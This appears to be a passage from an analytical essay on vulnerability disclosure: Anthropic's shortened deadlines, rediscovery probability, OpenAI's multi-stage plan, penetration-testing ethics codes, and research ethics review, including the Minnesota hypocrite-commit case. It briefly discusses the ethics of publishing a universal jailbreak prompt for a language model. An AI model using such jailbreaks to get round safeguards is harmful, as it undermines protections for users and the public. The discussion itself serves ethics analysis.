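Anthropic started with the same 90-day limit. On 16 November 2026 it replaced it, in Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

| | Reported before 1 January 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure, high and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Public disclosure, all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
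| Escalation if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 4 January 2027. If the maintainer hasn't replied by 19 January, Anthropic will aim to bring in a coordinator. Disclosure is due on 3 February, but a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, which moves disclosure to 17 February. If attackers start using the flaw, the target drops from 30 days to seven, and the maintainer can get seven more.

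The policy is less clear about what happens if the maintainer patches the flaw early, say on 14 January. Under one clause, Anthropic shares details at the deadline or when a patch is released, "whichever comes first", which would be 14 January. Under another, it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details", which would be 13 February. The two clauses are compatible if "details" means a short notice and "full technical details" means everything an attacker would need, but the policy doesn't define either term. Garrity had complained about the same two clauses in the earlier version, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, and the November revision changed the numbers without resolving the ambiguity.

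Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The old norms assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed, and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime. AI models can now help write the fixes, and when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

A shorter window should also reduce G, the gain from breaking a promise, because a stolen exploit is worth less if the flaw will be public in 30 days instead of 90. This holds only if users can patch by then, because otherwise publication gives the exploit to everyone.

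Anthropic makes exceptions to the new limits. It will agree a timeline with the vendor where software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or where the fix requires a change to an internet standard. The limits also don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noticed that Anthropic hadn't said which deadline those findings follow. This could affect many reports. Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November shows that it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without the check by an outside firm that the others received. Its own staff may have reviewed some of them, but the dashboard doesn't show how many.

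### The overdue reports

In its November announcement, Anthropic also admitted that it had not disclosed some high- and critical-severity flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, missing its own deadline. It didn't say how many. Its remedy was to notify the maintainers that they had another 30 days before it published the reports on its dashboard. If the notices went out on the day of the announcement, the extension ends on 16 December 2026. The remedy didn't cover lower-severity flaws, which can also be overdue.

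About three weeks after the ledger opened in May, Garrity counted ten undisclosed findings that were already past 90 days and another 168 that would reach that point within a month. He called the next 30 days "the real test" of whether Anthropic would follow its policy, and Anthropic did not follow it for at least some serious flaws.

The dashboard shows that by 2 November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, or 71%, but had patched only 12% of the flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, so all of those reports were more than 90 days old by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to these oldest reports, 967 flaws would still have been unpatched after the deadline. That figure is probably too high, because Anthropic has since removed many duplicates from its totals. It may also have granted extensions or published some unpatched flaws. The dashboard doesn't give a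 total for published findings, but it lists about 95 public CVE records (entries in the standard catalogue of known flaws) out of 230 that the program had received. Several hundred reports were probably overdue and unpublished.

Anthropic's decision to extend the 90-day deadline is understandable. Publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws at once would have helped attackers far more than users, which would have defeated the deadline's purpose. But a maintainer who has seen a 90-day deadline pass without consequence has less reason to take a 30-day one seriously. Anthropic also made the decision alone, under a policy that lets it adjust deadlines without outside approval.

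### What the hashes prove

Project Zero names the affected product within about a week. Anthropic instead publishes a hash and keeps the product secret until the disclosure window closes. Its ledger held 7,349 hashes on 2 November.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic puts the details of a finding into one file, including the project, the bug's location and description, the steps to reproduce it, its severity ratings and a separate hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic runs the file through SHA-3-512, a standard function that turns any text into a 512-bit number, and publishes the number. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the number to the file, and changing a single character in the file would produce a completely different number. When the window closes, Anthropic releases the file so that anyone can recompute the hash.

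A match proves that Anthropic had this exact text when it published the hash. The company can't later soften the description, raise the severity, or claim to have found a bug that it read about elsewhere after that date.

The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and are much weaker evidence. Anthropic warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants a reliable date has to save a copy of the ledger. If a hash appears in a copy saved on 2 November, the finding existed by 2 November.

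A hash can't show who has used a finding, whether the finding is real, or whether the maintainer ever received the report. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a hash for every finding, and the ledger has far fewer entries than the 37,966 candidates on the dashboard.

Withdrawn entries are another gap. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the hash and date stay on the ledger, but the company never releases the file. The reason may be innocent, such as a duplicate entry or a corrected typo that produced a new hash, but an outsider couldn't tell such a withdrawal from an attempt to bury a finding.

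Anthropic publishes its corrections. Three totals in its November update were lower than in October's, and the company explained that many of its reported findings had been duplicates of one another. Outsiders could have noticed the drop, but they have to trust Anthropic's explanation for it.

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

Rediscovery is the main argument for shorter deadlines, and it can be put into a formula. Suppose other people find a given secret flaw at a steady average rate λ per year. Let S(t) be the chance that nobody else has found it after t years. In a short interval dt, the chance that someone finds it, given that nobody has so far, is λdt. So S shrinks in proportion to itself:

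dS/dt = −λS, which gives S(t) = e^(−λt)

The chance that at least one other party has found the flaw by time t is then

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If 20% of flaws are found again within a year, at a constant rate λ, then e^(−λ) = 0.8 and λ is about 0.223 per year. Ninety days is 0.247 of a year, so the probability of rediscovery within 90 days is 1 − e^(−0.055), or about 5.4%. For 30 days it is about 1.8%.

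The table also includes a lower assumed rate of 5.7% a year and a much higher one, at which a third of flaws are found again within 90 days.

| Assumed rediscovery | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% within a year | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 20% within a year | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 20% |
| One third within 90 days | 12.6% | 18.4% | 33.3% | 81% |

At the middle rate, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 means that about 36 fewer flaws in every 1,000 are rediscovered during the embargo. At the highest rate, the reduction is about 207 in every 1,000, so a rule that is sensible at the middle rate could be reckless at the highest.

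The steady rate is the weakest assumption, because some bugs are much easier to find than others. Suppose a third of flaws are so shallow that anyone with a new model finds them within two weeks, and nobody ever finds the rest. The 90-day figure would still be 33.3%, but the 30-day figure would be the same, so the shorter deadline would achieve nothing. Reality presumably lies between this case and a steady rate, so the formula probably overstates what a shorter deadline can do.

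Attackers may also know about the flaw before the finder does, as Google argued in 2015. If the chance of that is a, the total chance that attackers know about the flaw becomes 1 − (1 − a)e^(−λt). A deadline can reduce t but not a.

The clock in the formula also starts when the finder discovers the flaw, whereas in Anthropic's policy it starts when Anthropic sends the report. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November, but only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,100 or so are duplicates, or bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rest are real flaws that Anthropic and its partners know about but maintainers don't. No deadline applies to these flaws yet, and other people's models can find them in the meantime. Anthropic blames limited capacity for the delay.

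### Old estimates and new evidence

The two lower rates in the table come from research published in 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits (exploits for flaws that the vendor doesn't know about). They estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris of Harvard studied records of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly from browsers and other open-source projects, and estimated the rate at 15% to 20%.

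Neither sample was random. People who collect exploits for long-term use prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, which would lower RAND's estimate. The Harvard records came from heavily searched software, which would raise Harvard's estimate.

The 2026 evidence is much rougher but suggests a higher rate of rediscovery. In a May mailing-list discussion titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) wrote that the maintainers of Samba, a file-sharing system, "see maybe a third" of valid security bugs reported more than once. He was replying to Clemens Lang, who had described several independent groups using language models to find the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Garrity suggests that some of the flaws maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them may also be rediscoveries. He also mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that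 AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both that flaw and a second one. The maintainers patched the two flaws together in October 2026.

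Anthropic also reports that its rediscovery rate is rising, but doesn't publish the rate. The company could probably measure it better than anyone, because it knows when it found each bug and, in many cases, when a maintainer replied that someone else had already reported it.

Bagnall's "maybe a third" is one maintainer's impression of one project, and he gave no period for it, so the 90 days in the table are an assumption. Selection bias also affects the figure in both directions. Samba is a well-known target, and many people may point the same new model at it in the same month, so less popular software would probably see fewer duplicates. Maintainers who receive many duplicates are also more likely to write about them. But attackers who find a bug don't report it, so the count omits their discoveries. Duplicate reports also tend to stop once the fix is public, so the count misses any rediscovery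 that a longer embargo would have allowed.

This evidence is enough to reject a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year for popular open-source software in 2026, and probably 20% as well, but not to establish the actual rate.

### Whether maintainers can fix flaws in 30 days

One objection to shorter deadlines is that they don't give projects more programmers to write fixes. Project Zero designed its rule to push companies that had the resources to fix flaws but were choosing to wait, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers with a backlog. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter that launched an industry coalition in June 2026, warned that AI was rapidly outpacing maintainers' capacity to patch the flaws it discovered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all joined the coalition. In a related complaint from Red Hat, which sells and maintains Linux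 software, *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) argues that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, however fast AI is.

Fixing the PHP flaws involved difficult choices about compatibility, reliability and other people's extensions, according to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026). Early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws had surfaced in follow-up work to a 2024 audit, and the PHP Foundation blamed a lack of resources and its own decision-making for weaknesses in its response. Calif found its flaw in August, and the patch came out on 21 October. Under Anthropic's new rule, even a report sent on 31 August would have reached its deadline on 14 October, including the 14-day extension. That is a week before the patch was ready, although the project had paid engineers and help from several large companies. Anthropic's clause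 for exceptionally complex fixes might have covered PHP, but only at Anthropic's discretion.

Project Zero's tables offer some support for the other side. They list 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had fixed by early November. Only 19 of the fixes took 30 days or less, and 29 took 45 days or less. The slow fixes came mostly from commercial vendors. Samsung, for example, often took more than 70 days. Ten of the reports went to three open-source projects, the Linux kernel, the font library FreeType and the image library libheif. Nine of those were fixed within 30 days, and the tenth took 31. This is faster than one might expect from the complaints. But these projects received a handful of carefully written reports from Project Zero, while some maintainers who get reports from Anthropic have received far more. The vendors also knew they had 90 days, so some could probably have been faster.

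Anthropic has responded to the pressure on maintainers by doing more of the work itself. It includes a suggested patch where it can, and it offers maintainers free scanning and, if they qualify, six months of free access to its models. Others are trying to reduce the number of reports. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by the software firm Chainguard, merges duplicates and sends the rest to maintainers in batches. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Akrites is setting up a shared response team and a standard disclosure process. These measures seem more likely to speed up fixes than a tighter deadline alone, though a deadline may help show where they are needed.

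### Whether to have embargoes at all

Some maintainers would go much further than Anthropic. In the same mailing-list discussion, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers (which translate web names into addresses) seemed to agree. An embargo requires them to use private mailing lists, negotiate dates and duplicate work, and they doubt it still keeps flaws secret.

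Bagnall countered that it is now more important for distributions to release fixes at the same time, because language models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working exploit. Once the first distribution ships a fix, all those that haven't are in danger. Releasing together requires some advance notice, and therefore some secrecy.

Both arguments can be right. The embargo should be short if flaws don't stay secret for long, but some embargo is still needed if patches reveal them. A few days of coordination after the fix is ready would meet both concerns better than months of silence while someone writes the fix. Bagnall suspected that the right approach depends on how people install the software. Some of his colleagues seem to work full-time on planning upgrades of OpenStack, a cloud platform, while their own workstations update the download tool curl automatically.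 A sudden release is tolerable for curl but could leave OpenStack operators exposed for weeks.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI drew different lessons from PHP. On 21 October 2026, the day of the patches, it proposed a process for critical flaws in software that many other products depend on. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use advanced models to look for ways around the fix and for similar bugs.
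2. Selected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for instance, or a security vendor might write filters to block attacks.
3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch is released, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping operators to install it.

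Whether an organisation hears early depends on how many others it protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision. Each participant receives only what its job requires, which for some includes a working exploit. The group would revisit the timeline if the flaw leaked, attackers began to use it, a public patch revealed it, or slow progress on the fix put users at greater risk.

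Telling more people early protects more systems on release day, but each additional recipient could leak the details. If every recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients and 39% with fifty. The PHP group hoped to keep the flaws secret until patches were available. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) judged that the group "almost pulled it off" before the process broke down at release. Many sites went offline in advance as a precaution.

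OpenAI's plan specifies who should learn what, and in which order, in far more detail than Anthropic's policy does, but it sets no deadline. OpenAI is asking maintainers, researchers and operators how long disclosure windows should be, and how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks. Uncertainty about these questions is reasonable in 2026. But until OpenAI sets a deadline, a flaw could stay in the plan's second stage for a year without anyone breaking a promise.

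## Penetration-testing codes and research ethics review

A company that misses its own disclosure deadline is accountable mostly to itself, but some security researchers are also accountable to their peers. Without going to court, a professional body can revoke a credential that a penetration tester needs to get work, and an academic conference can refuse a paper that a researcher needs for a career. These sanctions only affect people who want the credential or the publication, and only when their peers find out what they did.

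### The tester's job and the permission behind it

A penetration tester breaks into computer systems at their owner's request, under a contract and a written scope. The scope typically lists the systems the tester may attack, the dates, and any methods the client has ruled out. The tester looks for flaws, exploits some of them to show how far an intruder could get, and writes a report that lets the client reproduce each attack and fix the cause. The tester then has working instructions for breaking into the client's systems. If one of the flaws is in a commercial product, the same attack may work on thousands of other companies.

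Written permission separates penetration testing from a crime. A tester who exceeds the agreed scope can be prosecuted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or Britain's Computer Misuse Act. But permission to enter a system doesn't settle what the tester may later do with the findings, so contracts and professional codes have to cover that.

ISC2, a membership body best known for its CISSP certificate, requires everyone it certifies to follow its Code of Ethics. The code has four canons: protect society, act honourably and legally, serve "principals" (employers and clients) competently, and advance the profession. When canons conflict, the earlier one takes priority, according to a training company's guide, *The ISC2 code of ethics* (Peters, 2025).

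Suppose a client sells a product with a dangerous flaw, doesn't intend to fix it, and tells the tester to keep quiet. The first canon of ISC2's code favours warning the public. But under ISC2's guidance on the first two canons, as Peters lists it, members should preserve public trust in systems, observe all contracts and avoid "unnecessary alarms". The tester could defend either warning the public or keeping quiet, so the code would be a weak basis for punishing either choice.

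In February 2026 ISC2 added a longer document, the *Code of Professional Conduct*, which limits privileged access to authorised and legal purposes and makes professionals responsible for reporting vulnerabilities that could put people at risk. It has no rule about keeping or reusing an exploit. Casey Marks, ISC2's chief operating officer, acknowledged in IT Brew's *ISC2 debuts code of conduct for cybersecurity profession* (2026) that there is "not a specific compliance or enforcement mechanism", and said the members would debate one. The older code remains enforceable by sanction, but its rules have very little detail.

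EC-Council, which certifies "ethical hackers", tells members in its code to keep client information confidential, make sure that every test is authorised and legal, and stay away from malicious hackers. FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams (which deal with break-ins after they happen), addresses its ethics guidelines to teams. These include duties of confidentiality, authorisation, coordinated disclosure and responsible data collection.

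### CREST's rule against reuse

CREST, which started in Britain, accredits testing companies and certifies individual testers. Its code requires consultants to keep data and research from earlier assignments confidential and not to use them in other assignments. The AI companies' policies contain no firm promise about use. CREST's code uses "will" for requirements, including the ban on reuse, and "should" for recommendations, such as reporting serious flaws to the vendor or system owner.

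The reuse rule may be too strict. Suppose a tester finds a zero-day in a bank's remote-access software, and the next client, a hospital, runs the same software. Read literally, the rule forbids the tester from trying the exploit on the hospital, although a criminal who had found it would do so at once. CREST lets consultants who change employers use experience from their old job but not confidential information, and it is hard to tell which of these a tester's memory of a bug is. The best solution is to report the flaw to the vendor, if the bank agrees. Once the patch is public, anyone can check the hospital for the flaw.

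The rule applies only to assignments in which a CREST member company has mentioned CREST in the client's contract, so the same tester can do other work that the code doesn't cover. A client that wants to prevent reuse could ban it in its own contract, which would give it a right to sue that the code alone doesn't obviously provide.

### A complaint from filing to expulsion

Suppose the tester uses the exploit on the hospital and the bank finds out. The bank should first try to settle the complaint with the tester and the testing company. If that fails, it emails CREST, which promises to acknowledge the complaint within three business days. Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process (Individuals)* (2025), two senior managers investigate and a third oversees them. CREST asks both sides to agree to the procedure, and can then demand documents and interviews from the testing company. It sends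 the tester an initial view, the tester replies with evidence, and CREST issues its recommendations. Sometimes outside experts accepted by all parties review the case before CREST issues them.

If CREST recommends revoking the tester's qualification, it may tell the members of its councils, who must first sign a non-disclosure agreement for that case. The tester can appeal to the International Council, and the managers who made the original decision take no part in the appeal. CREST expects to deal with most complaints within eight weeks. But if the bank sues, or the tester goes to an employment tribunal, CREST will probably wait for the ruling before making a final decision, so in the worst cases its sanction is likely to come after any legal penalty.

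If the tester also holds an ISC2 certificate, the bank can complain to ISC2 under the third canon. It has to send a notarised affidavit that names the canon and includes all the evidence, because ISC2's ethics committee doesn't investigate and can't compel anyone to testify. *Sec Ops and Administration*, crelemental's personal study notes, reproduces the procedure in more detail. The tester gets 30 days to respond, and the committee may treat silence as agreement with the allegations. If the tester disputes them, the bank carries the burden of proof. The committee must prefer the most limited action that fits its findings, and both sides get 14 days to comment before the board decides.

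| | CREST | ISC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Clients or potential clients of a member company, or CREST itself | Anyone under the first two canons, principals under the third, fellow professionals under the fourth |
| Form | Email, then a formal complaint in an agreed format | Notarised affidavit |
| Power to investigate | Can require evidence and interviews from member companies | None |
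| Heaviest sanction on a person | Loss of all CREST qualifications and an indefinite exam ban | Loss of certification |
| Appeal | To the International Council | None |
| Publicity | Confidential, but CREST may inform "appropriate third parties" | Keeps names from the public, but the board may publish its actions |

CREST's procedure is better in most respects, including that it lets CREST look for evidence. But somebody still has to notice the misuse. The hospital has no reason to complain about a thorough test, and the bank can't see what is on the tester's laptop.

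A colleague is the most likely witness to a breach of the code. ISC2 requires members to follow its complaint procedure when they see another member breach the code, and may treat failure to do so as a breach. But according to crelemental's notes, the procedure accepts complaints only from people who claim that the behaviour injured them, so a colleague who merely saw the exploit on the wrong machine might not qualify. According to the same text, the board does not "expect, invite, solicit, or encourage such complaints" by publishing the procedure.

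### Missing complaint totals

There is little public information about how often these bodies punish anyone. ISC2's ethics committee page describes the committee's remit but does not give the number of complaints or sanctions. CREST keeps investigations and the details of recommendations confidential. ISSA, another association of security professionals, also provides for confidential review in its *Ethics Complaint Review Process* (2024).

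Other professions publish more about complaints. CIPD, the British body for human-resources staff, received 246 complaint enquiries between July 2024 and June 2025, of which 91 concerned its members. It concluded six investigations, had 14 still open, and sent none to a full conduct hearing. This record is a weak deterrent, but members can at least see that complaints sometimes lead to investigations.

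There are decent reasons to keep individual security cases secret. The accusation may be false, and a full account of what a tester did with an exploit could reveal the flaw or embarrass the client. A yearly total would do neither. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether testers behave well or are rarely investigated. The lack of a total also weakens deterrence, because testers who never hear of a sanction have no reason to think one is likely. Nagin found that certainty of punishment deters better than severity, which suggests that a few published suspensions would deter testers more than a threat of permanent expulsion that nobody has seen carried out.

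### The CREST exam files

The best-documented disciplinary case in penetration testing is about exam notes. In August 2020 somebody posted hundreds of files on GitHub and Dropbox, some with the branding of NCC Group, a large British security company and CREST member. An investigator whom CREST appointed from outside the industry found content of concern in 25 of roughly 400 files, according to Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*. These included "brain dumps", candidates' written recollections of the exam.

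The investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and traced the breaches to two occasions between 2012 and 2014. An NCC Group employee had improperly discussed the exams, and someone else had made notes based on them. Both had broken CREST's code and its non-disclosure agreements. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer.

NCC Group didn't meet CREST's threshold for expulsion, so CREST imposed new security and process requirements on it instead. CREST's president, Ian Glover, called the response "entirely proportionate". His view is understandable, since CREST found no anomalies to suggest that candidates had profited, and NCC Group (2021) stressed that the investigation had found no evidence that the company knew of or condoned the activity. But Muncaster reports complaints that the people who broke the rules went largely unpunished. Brian Honan, a security consultant,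 told him that the industry lacks accountability for individuals, companies and certification bodies.

Exam questions resemble vulnerability data in some ways. They are confidential, people who have signed agreements can easily copy them, and a colleague can quietly reuse them. CREST had a strong reason to protect its exams, because its income and reputation depend on them. Yet it didn't learn of the breaches for at least six years, and then only because somebody put the files on the public internet. According to PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage*, nobody established who that was. If the files had stayed on a company server, CREST would probably never have known. A client's exploit on a tester's laptop would be harder to discover, because the profession has less interest in looking for it.

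CREST also had close ties to the company it was judging, NCC Group. CREST's British chair was a director there and recused himself from the case. The panel that considered the investigator's findings consisted of NCC Group's industry peers, whom CREST's members had elected. Peers understand the work, but they may also compete with the accused company or hope to work for it. Publishing the evidence would have let outsiders judge whether the panel was too lenient, but in May 2021 CREST announced that the investigator's full report was "confidential and cannot be made public", according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). CREST issued its own report and a final statement that August.

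### Incident responders who ran ransomware attacks

A much more serious betrayal came to court in 2025. US prosecutors charged Ryan Goldberg, an incident-response manager at the security firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin, who negotiated with ransomware gangs for the firm DigitalMint, with carrying out ransomware attacks in 2023. In such attacks, criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment to release it. Both men pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to obstruct commerce by extortion, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

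According to the US Justice Department, the men and a third conspirator extorted about $1.2 million from one victim. They had agreed to give 20% to the criminals who ran the ransomware, and split the rest three ways. That left about $320,000 each:

0.8 × $1.2 million ÷ 3 = $320,000

This is G in the deterrence condition. If a conspirator had expected a 10% chance of losing a certificate, the loss would have had to exceed $3.2 million to outweigh the gain. No certificate is worth that much. A long prison sentence might be that great a loss, but the threat of one didn't stop these men either. They may have thought the chance of being caught was far below 10%, or not thought about it carefully.

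The incident responders' employers presumably had rules against extortion, and every code in this section forbids it. They were punished under criminal law after investigators traced the attacks. The case shows that working in incident response, despite the trust it involves, doesn't guarantee good conduct. The same caution applies to plans that give vulnerability data to "trusted" responders before the public hears of a flaw. The case doesn't show that professional codes are useless, because people who would respect a code don't appear in indictments.

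For ordinary testers, most of the constraint seems to come from the client, who decides what the tester may access, receives the report, can sue or refuse to pay, and can tell other clients. Criminal law reinforces the client's control by making permission essential. The codes help when they give a conscientious tester guidance on a case the contract doesn't cover, as CREST's reuse rule does. They don't seem to help much in detecting violations.

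### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A code might also work without any threat, by reminding people of what they already believe. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each required an ethical decision. Telling participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery had no observed effect on their decisions compared with a control group.

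Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, cite the experiment as evidence that such codes don't significantly affect professionals' decisions. That is a little stronger than the result allows. Assuming two equal groups of 84, the smallest difference that the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting on a single scenario is about

2.8 × √(2/84) ≈ 0.43 standard deviations

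This is a moderate effect, and the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one. The participants were also answering hypothetical questions, they had nothing to gain from a bad answer, and no disciplinary body enforced the code. The experiment is good evidence that showing developers a general code once doesn't greatly change their judgement, but it is weaker evidence about a specific rule that an employer repeats and enforces.

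Some later evidence points the other way, though it doesn't come from software. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, had 21,506 people play a game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Some first made one of 21 promises to be honest. Ten of the promises raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the others had no significant effect. The participants had real money at stake and made the promise just before the temptation. A tester who reaffirms a code once a year is in a different position. A short, specific promise each time someone downloads an exploit might work better, but it probably wouldn't stop a determined thief.

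### The Menlo Report and ethics boards

University researchers usually have no client to set the scope of their work. Their main ethical guidance is the Menlo Report of 2011, which adapted the rules of medical research for computing. It has four principles:

- Respect for persons: get informed consent and protect vulnerable people.
- Beneficence: weigh possible harms against benefits, and protect confidentiality.
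- Justice: share burdens and benefits fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest: among other things, comply with the law.

A researcher may find a universal jailbreak and want to publish the prompt. Under the Menlo Report, beneficence requires weighing how much publication would help defenders against how much it would help attackers, including those who would have found the jailbreak anyway. Justice requires considering the people whom misuse would harm, who may never have used the model. These are the right questions, but the principles don't provide a way to answer them. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recommend the report as a starting point but criticise its lack of practical guidance. The US Department of Homeland Security has since marked it as archived and hasn't replaced it.

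An ethics board applies principles like these to a particular study before it begins. In the US, all government-funded research on human subjects needs approval from such a board, called an institutional review board. Research on software generally doesn't need approval, even when a mistake could hurt millions of users. Researchers outside the US may not have a board at all.

Most ethics boards know much more about surveys and medical trials than about exploits. In *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Research Ethics Review*, Reidsma, van der Ham and Continella tried to fix this at the University of Twente in the Netherlands with a short questionnaire that researchers fill in before a study starts. It covers whether the work could reveal weaknesses in existing systems, whether it involves malicious software or outside machines on the internet, and whether it might accidentally uncover illegal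 behaviour. The last question is about how the researchers will handle disclosure.

The form's questions overlap on purpose. A researcher who doesn't expect to find anything dangerous may answer "no" to the question about accidental discovery, but a "yes" to the one about outside machines would still prompt the reviewer to ask. Most AI red-teaming would require a "yes" to the question about weaknesses, so a board using this form would at least hear about it. The form still depends on honest, well-informed answers and a reviewer who can see their implications. In 2023 the Twente group knew of no academic institution with a policy for disclosing flaws found in research, even though academic researchers were finding many.

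### What review missed at Minnesota

An experiment on the Linux kernel's maintainers was an embarrassment for this system. Researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether someone could slip a vulnerability into open-source software by hiding it in a small, apparently helpful patch, which they called a "hypocrite commit". They sent some of these patches to the maintainers without telling them about the experiment.

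The maintainers were volunteers and employees whose time and trust the researchers were using, so they were research subjects in any ordinary sense. The researchers didn't recognise this or seek approval beforehand. Peer reviewers advised them to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the work was not human-subjects research. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's leading conferences, accepted the paper.

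The board may have followed its own definition of a human subject, but that definition didn't cover most of what was wrong. The researchers had deceived the maintainers and risked putting a bug into software that much of the world depends on. The Twente questionnaire might not have revealed the deception either. Its cybersecurity questions would probably have revealed the risk to the software, but its consent questions are in a separate part for studies with human participants. A researcher who doesn't think of maintainers as participants would skip that part.

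The kernel maintainers whom the researchers had deceived imposed the sanction. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, the maintainer who later answered questions about Copy Fail, banned the university from contributing to the kernel. Maintainers began to remove or re-examine its earlier patches. The researchers withdrew their paper a few days later. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board then reviewed the university's earlier contributions and found the vast majority correct.

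The kernel community controlled access that the university wanted, and could withhold it without a hearing. This made the sanction fast but also rather indiscriminate, since it affected colleagues who had done nothing wrong. That breadth may have had one useful effect, because a department that can lose its access over one project has a strong incentive to watch its own members.

The researchers had described the experiment in a paper under their own names, so everyone knew whom to punish, and the chance of tracing the breach in the deterrence condition was close to 1. If they had sent the patches anonymously and kept the results to themselves, the maintainers might never have connected the patches with the university.

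### What conferences now require

The affair helped persuade conferences to examine research ethics themselves. IEEE Security and Privacy created a research ethics committee to examine papers that reviewers flag. For its 2025 Security Symposium, another of the field's four top conferences, USENIX published detailed ethics guidelines. Authors needn't follow them exactly, but they must consider ethics thoroughly and act ethically, and USENIX warns that a review board's approval may not be enough.

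USENIX's firmest rule is on disclosure. It expects authors to report a vulnerability to the responsible party as soon as they discover it, unless they have strong and convincing reasons to wait. The conference may reject a paper or send it back for revision if the authors haven't disclosed the flaw before submission and can't justify the delay.

This promise is better than most that AI companies have written for themselves, because it has a clear starting point and authors can't change it when it becomes inconvenient. Reviewers can ask for evidence of the disclosure, and a rejection is a serious setback for an academic. USENIX also bars authors from going ahead despite a harm they foresee and then earning credit for explaining how others might avoid it.

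For the 2026 symposium, USENIX requires every submission to analyse who could be affected by the research, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*. The requirement is partly meant to make authors consider risks earlier. Paschal Amusuo, who helped write a guide to the new requirements, admitted that many researchers, including himself, had considered risks only when writing the paper. He believes the rules now push them to do so when planning the research. That is plausible, but it is his impression, and his work on the guide may have influenced it.

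### A year of papers

Sri Ramulu and colleagues provide the best account of how security researchers discuss ethics in their papers. They examined all 1,154 papers from the four top conferences in 2024, before the stricter USENIX rules. Three researchers recorded which ethical issues each paper mentioned. They read the early batches together or in pairs, but only one person read most of the papers after the first 460. The lead author rechecked a random tenth.

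In a review of 1,154 papers, 839 (73%) had no discussion of ethics. Most of these presented theory, proofs, system designs or methods for finding bugs, and did not report specific flaws. Such work can still help attackers, who can use the same bug-finding tools. Of the other 315 papers, 270 had a dedicated ethics section. Vulnerability disclosure appeared in 257 papers, but only 159 discussed how to balance or reduce harms, and 36 mentioned the Menlo Report by name.

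Splitting the papers by whether they involved human subjects shows how closely ethical discussion follows the boards' traditional territory:

| Papers | Total | Discuss ethics | Mention a review board |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human subjects | 116 | 102 (88%) | 99 (85%) |
| Without human subjects | 1,038 | 213 (21%) | 52 (5%) |

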